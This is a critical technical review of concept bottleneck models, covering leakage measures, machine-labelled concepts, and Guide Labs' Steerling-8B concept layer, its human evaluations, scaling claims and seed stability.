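Mutual information is hard to estimate from few examples. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

Debole and colleagues measure leakage without estimating information directly. They sort the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the answer, then train two simple classifiers to predict the answer from the first concept, the first two, and so on. One classifier uses the true concept values and the other uses the network's scores. If the second does better, the network's scores must contain extra information about the answer. The leakage score is the second classifier's total gain over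 the first, divided by the largest gain possible. For example, with two concepts, suppose the classifier using true values reaches 0.5 with the first concept and 0.9 with both, where 1 is perfect. If the classifier using the network's scores reaches 0.9 and 1.0, the gains are 0.4 and 0.1 out of a possible 0.5 and 0.1, so the leakage score is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

This measure can miss a concept whose name is wrong. If a score labelled "red crown" actually tracks beak length, the measure counts the score as leakage only if it predicts the answer better than the true crown colour would.

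### Closing the gap, or leaving it open

To stop the leak, hard concept bottleneck models round the scores before passing them to the label predictor. In the example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the leak but leaves the network unable to tell crows from blackbirds. That loss of accuracy is the correct result, since "black wing" doesn't distinguish the two birds.

A softer variant treats each score as a probability, draws several yes-or-no values from it and averages the resulting predictions. This doesn't fully solve the problem. A crow's score of 0.7 produces a "no" in 30 percent of draws, and a blackbird's 0.9 does so in 10 percent. A label predictor trained on such draws learns to predict "crow" with a probability of 0.75 after a "no" and 0.44 after a "yes". Averaged over many draws, the probability of "crow" is 0.53 for a crow and 0.47 for a blackbird, so the network still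 classifies every bird correctly.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that forbidding leakage altogether can make a model less accurate. If the concept list is incomplete, the label predictor has to get the remaining information some other way. Some designs add a bypass, an unlabelled channel that carries information from the image directly to the label predictor, and removing it can reduce accuracy considerably. A developer can at least measure how much the prediction depends on a bypass, whereas information hidden in the score for "black wing" looks like evidence about wings.

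In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the concept scores with text. A multimodal model describes each image in ordinary language, and a classifier predicts the answer from this caption alone. They call the design leakage-free by construction, and it does prevent information from being hidden in the decimal places of scores. But a caption can still give away the answer, for example by naming the species. The captioning model might also habitually use different words for the two birds, though a reader can see those words.

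### Concepts labelled by other models

Few datasets have concept labels, and collecting them is expensive. Many developers therefore use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. One of them, CLIP, converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, so a program can score how well "black wing" fits a photograph by comparing their lists. Others can answer questions about whether a concept is present.

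The post-hoc concept bottleneck model applies this to an existing network. A developer removes the network's final classifier, compares its internal features with a set of concept vectors and trains a new classifier on the results. The vectors can come from CLIP's text encoder, or from images with and without each concept. If the concepts don't carry enough information, the developer can add a residual layer that bypasses them. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the original experiments in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). They generally confirmed that the method preserves the original network's performance and doesn't require a dataset with concept labels. They couldn't reproduce the claim that users can edit the model's behaviour through its concepts, the claim that depends most on the concepts meaning what their names suggest.

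Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether the concepts were present in the images. They used the version that learns its vectors from labelled bird photographs, so CLIP can't explain the results. For each test image, they ranked the concepts by value times weight and checked the top ones against the human annotations. The top-ranked concept was present in only 49.3 percent of all images and 55.4 percent of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, which has a black throat, the top-ranked concept was "white throat".

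An absent concept in an explanation isn't always a mistake. Concept values in this model can be negative, and a negative value multiplied by a negative weight counts in favour of a class, so "white throat" may rank highly because the throat isn't white. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top one was present in 84.3 percent of images, which fits this reading. But a user who sees "white throat" in a list of reasons won't take it to mean that the throat isn't white.

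The poor results on the location test are harder to excuse. Aysel and colleagues marked the one-twelfth of each image where the most important concept was most active, and checked whether it contained the centre of the correct body part. It did in 13.3 percent of cases, compared with about 8 percent expected for a randomly placed region of that size. Even a region covering half the image contained the correct point only 59 percent of the time.

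Debole and colleagues compared human and machine labels more directly, by giving every model the same list of concepts. The quality of the machine labels depended heavily on the images. On birds, the model Grounding DINO was right about 97 percent of the concepts it reported and found 90 percent of those present. On computer-generated shapes, no model did well. The most precise, CLIP, was right about only 32 percent of the concepts it reported and found 30 percent of those present. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the training data.

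The table shows results for photographs of celebrities and birds. For the celebrities, the task is to predict gender from concepts such as hair colour. A score of 1 is best for answers and concepts but worst for leakage.

| Source of concept labels | Faces: answers | Faces: concepts | Faces: leakage | Birds: answers | Birds: concepts | Birds: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (CBM) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
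| LLaVA (Naïve) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On faces, all the models with machine labels answered at least as well as the one with human labels, although their concepts were much worse. A developer who looked only at the answers would pick LF-CBM. Human labels didn't prevent leakage, and "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most. Leakage was low on birds, but that may be because the measure only detects scores that predict the species better than the true concepts do, and most of the machine-labelled concepts there were too poor to do so.

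Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so averages of 0.25 would mean that the models did far worse than chance. Perhaps the scores are on some other scale. The ranking fits the quality of the labels on birds, but I would not read much into the absolute values.

Another approach finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder and then names them with CLIP. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025) re-examined this method and found that many of the active concepts didn't appear to match their names. Its improved naming method produced more interpretable concepts in a user study but slightly lowered accuracy. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) refines machine-labelled concepts with a small number of human annotations.

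### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

Labelling concepts is a much larger problem for language models, because they can write about almost any subject. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Guide Labs' answer, an eight-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B. Guide Labs itself reported all the results below. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one token after another.

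Guide Labs built its concept library with a system called Atlas:

1. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model wrote tags for each chunk. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. It grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining clusters, and repeated merging of near-duplicates reduced the total further.
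3. It trained a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks of training text.

Nearly all of the library's 33,732 entries are topics, and the rest cover tone, references to demographic groups and subjects relevant to AI alignment. The names and labels come from AI models, so "human-understandable" is a claim that people can understand the concepts, not that people labelled them. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how relevant the assigned concepts were to their chunks. The average was 3.50 for concepts derived directly from tags and 2.94 for those assigned by the smaller model, which provided the training labels.

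The labels also apply to whole chunks, while Steerling computes concept values for each token. Training therefore combines the token values into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If three hidden tokens in a chunk have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for "football", the combined probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. The concept loss compares this number with the chunk's label.

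### A logit as a sum

In an ordinary language model, the last internal layer produces a hidden state h, a list of numbers from which the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible token. Steerling's concept layer splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, adds up the named concepts, each with its own learned direction multiplied by its current value. The second, û, does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the logit is a linear function of the hidden state, it splits in the same way:

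logit of token y = k̂ᵀW_y + û ᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for that token. Suppose the token "goal" has a logit of 4.0. The named concepts might contribute 1.5 (1.2 from "football" and 0.3 from "ambition"), the unnamed concepts 2.0 and the residual 0.5.

This decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, because the residual ε is defined as the hidden state minus the other two parts. It would be just as exact if every concept direction were random. They acknowledge that a large residual would make the decomposition "practically vacuous", and they use several training losses to try to prevent this. One trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct whatever the named ones leave out, and another discourages linear overlap between the two groups. They also randomly remove parts of the residual during training.

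Guide Labs measures the result by dividing the sum of the absolute contributions of the named and unnamed concepts by the total of all three contributions. For "goal", this gives (1.5 + 2.0)/4.0 = 87.5 percent. Steerling's average was 87.6 percent after its main training and 89.3 percent after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

The 87.6 percent figure is easy to misread because it combines named and unnamed concepts. In the example, concepts with human-readable names contribute only 37.5 percent, and that share could be 5 percent without changing the headline number. The main text doesn't report the split for the 87.6 percent, so readers can't tell from it how much of a typical prediction Steerling explains in words. Guide Labs also tried removing the residual completely, which raises the score to 100 percent by construction, but kept it because the model lost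 too much capability without it, so even a small share of the logit can evidently matter.

### What people made of the library

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs asked people to check. For each concept, Guide Labs listed "lifted" words, which are much more common in chunks with that concept than in the text as a whole. If a word makes up 2 percent of the text for one concept and 0.1 percent of all text, its lift is 20.

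In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these words and tried to name the concept. The sample contained 100 concepts from across the library's subject areas. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of 303 responses, were borderline in 27 percent and were incoherent or noisy in 17 percent.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well various names fitted the words for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Some names were deliberately wrong.

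| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas's own name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

Atlas's name had a 62 percent probability of beating a human one (95 percent confidence interval 58 to 66). This is good evidence that the language model names word lists well. But the test covered only 34 concepts, about a thousandth of the library, and the first phase suggests that a substantial minority of concepts have no clear meaning to name.

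More importantly, the participants judged words from the labelled training text, not Steerling's own concept values, so the study's result doesn't depend on the trained model. To check the names against the model, the researchers took the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most strongly and had a language model rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

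Steering is a more direct test, since adding a concept's direction to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. At the end of pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt naming it (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59), and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. The directions therefore influence the text in roughly the right way, partly because the model was trained to respond to them.

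### Do the concepts improve with scale?

Guide Labs claims in the paper that larger models become easier to understand. It trained smaller models with concept layers over a thousandfold range of compute, using both diffusion and conventional designs. All four of its interpretability measures improved with compute: the concept loss, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, the share of the logit outside the residual, and the match between concepts' names and the tokens they promote.

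The trend is real for these measures, but some of them are not very informative. Steerling's concept loss is 0.002, about the same as a predictor would get by ignoring the text and giving every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732. This is because the annotator assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk in the held-out test. Recall on the concepts that are present, or a ranking score, would be a much better measure.

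The overlap measure, where lower is better, didn't follow the trend reliably either. A fit to the smaller models based on compute alone predicted 2.16 for Steerling, and the actual value of 1.55 was better. But when Guide Labs used model size and the amount of data separately, which fitted the smaller models more closely, the prediction was 0.62, much better than Steerling's result. Overlap then rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. The match with promoted tokens also peaked in the first third of pretraining and then fell slightly, so more training of the same model doesn't always help.

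### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs found that adding the concept layer shifted the curve of performance against compute by only a small, fixed amount. The layer grows more slowly than the rest of the model, so its share of the parameters shrinks as models get larger. That share is about 89 percent in a model with ten million parameters, about 4 percent in Steerling and, by extrapolation, less than 1 percent in the largest models.

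On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6 percent before instruction tuning. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, ranged from 48.2 percent (LLaMA2 7B) to 67.3 percent (OLMo 2 7B). After instruction tuning, the gap was wider. Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 at 27.9 percent but far behind LLaMA3 8B at 55.4 percent.

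These comparisons can't isolate how much performance is lost to interpretability, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and compute. Guide Labs attributes part of Steerling's weakness to having too little mathematics and code in the training data and to hiding too many tokens late in pretraining. The smaller models are better evidence, since the researchers trained them with and without the concept layer on the same data. A second 8B model without the layer would settle the question, but it would require another large training run.

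CB-LLM, an earlier language model with a concept layer by Sun and colleagues (2025), works on a much smaller scale. Madsen and colleagues describe its concepts as lists made with ChatGPT for particular datasets, such as film reviews and news. The news concepts include world, sport, business and technology. A person could check every concept on such a list, which is impossible with Steerling's 33,732. But these news categories are also the dataset's labels, so "this is sports news because it is about sport" explains very little. Steerling's finer concepts can give a more useful reason for a prediction, provided that their names describe them accurately.

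### Leakage in a language model

Madsen and colleagues treat leakage as a failure of meaning rather than of calculation. If the value of "sports" also encodes the gender of the person in the text, its measured contribution to the logit is still correct, but the name describes only part of what it contributes. The same failure occurs in the example with the crows.

Their main defence is to replace the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training, so that the rest of the model can't learn to depend on hidden codes. They did this all the time at the start of pretraining and half the time by the end. During the next stage they reduced it to zero, to match ordinary use, where no labels are available. From then on the model learned its concepts and predictions together from soft scores, much like the joint training in which Margeloiu and colleagues detected extra information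 in 2021. The concept loss still keeps the values near their labels, but that leaves room for a code, as the crow example showed.

None of the four interpretability measures would detect a named concept such as "sports" also encoding gender. The overlap measure compares the named concepts as a group with the unnamed ones, and "sports" could encode gender without affecting that comparison. Researchers could test for this by taking chunks with the same "sports" label and checking whether the exact concept value predicts the gender of the person described. They could also round the values and see how much worse the model's predictions become.

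### Would another seed give the same explanation?

Guide Labs argues that its design addresses the problem of many equally good models having different explanations. It fixes the concept library before training, and every run has to divide its logits among the same named concepts in the same way. Runs will differ in their parameters but share the same "attribution interface."

This settles which concepts can appear in an explanation, but not how much each one contributes. For the token "goal", "football" might contribute 1.2 and "ambition" 0.3 in one run, and the reverse in another. Both runs have the same concepts and the same logit, but the main reason differs. Feng and colleagues deliberately trained concept bottleneck models to differ, and the models gave different reasons for the answer "beaver" even though they shared a fixed list of labelled concepts.

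Madsen and colleagues criticise sparse autoencoders because different seeds produce different features. Steerling's roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts are even more exposed to this problem than its named ones, because they have no labels to prevent it. The share of a prediction that passes through named concepts could also differ between runs without changing the combined 87.6 percent.

The main text doesn't compare models that differ only in their seed, so the argument remains untested. Testing it would be fairly easy, because Guide Labs has already trained many small models with the same library. Researchers could retrain one of them from several seeds, give all the copies the same text and compare how much each named concept contributes to each token. Because the copies would share concept names, researchers could skip the matching step that makes such comparisons difficult for SENN. They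 should report the named and unnamed parts separately and include tokens for which several related concepts are active, since credit can most easily shift between names there.
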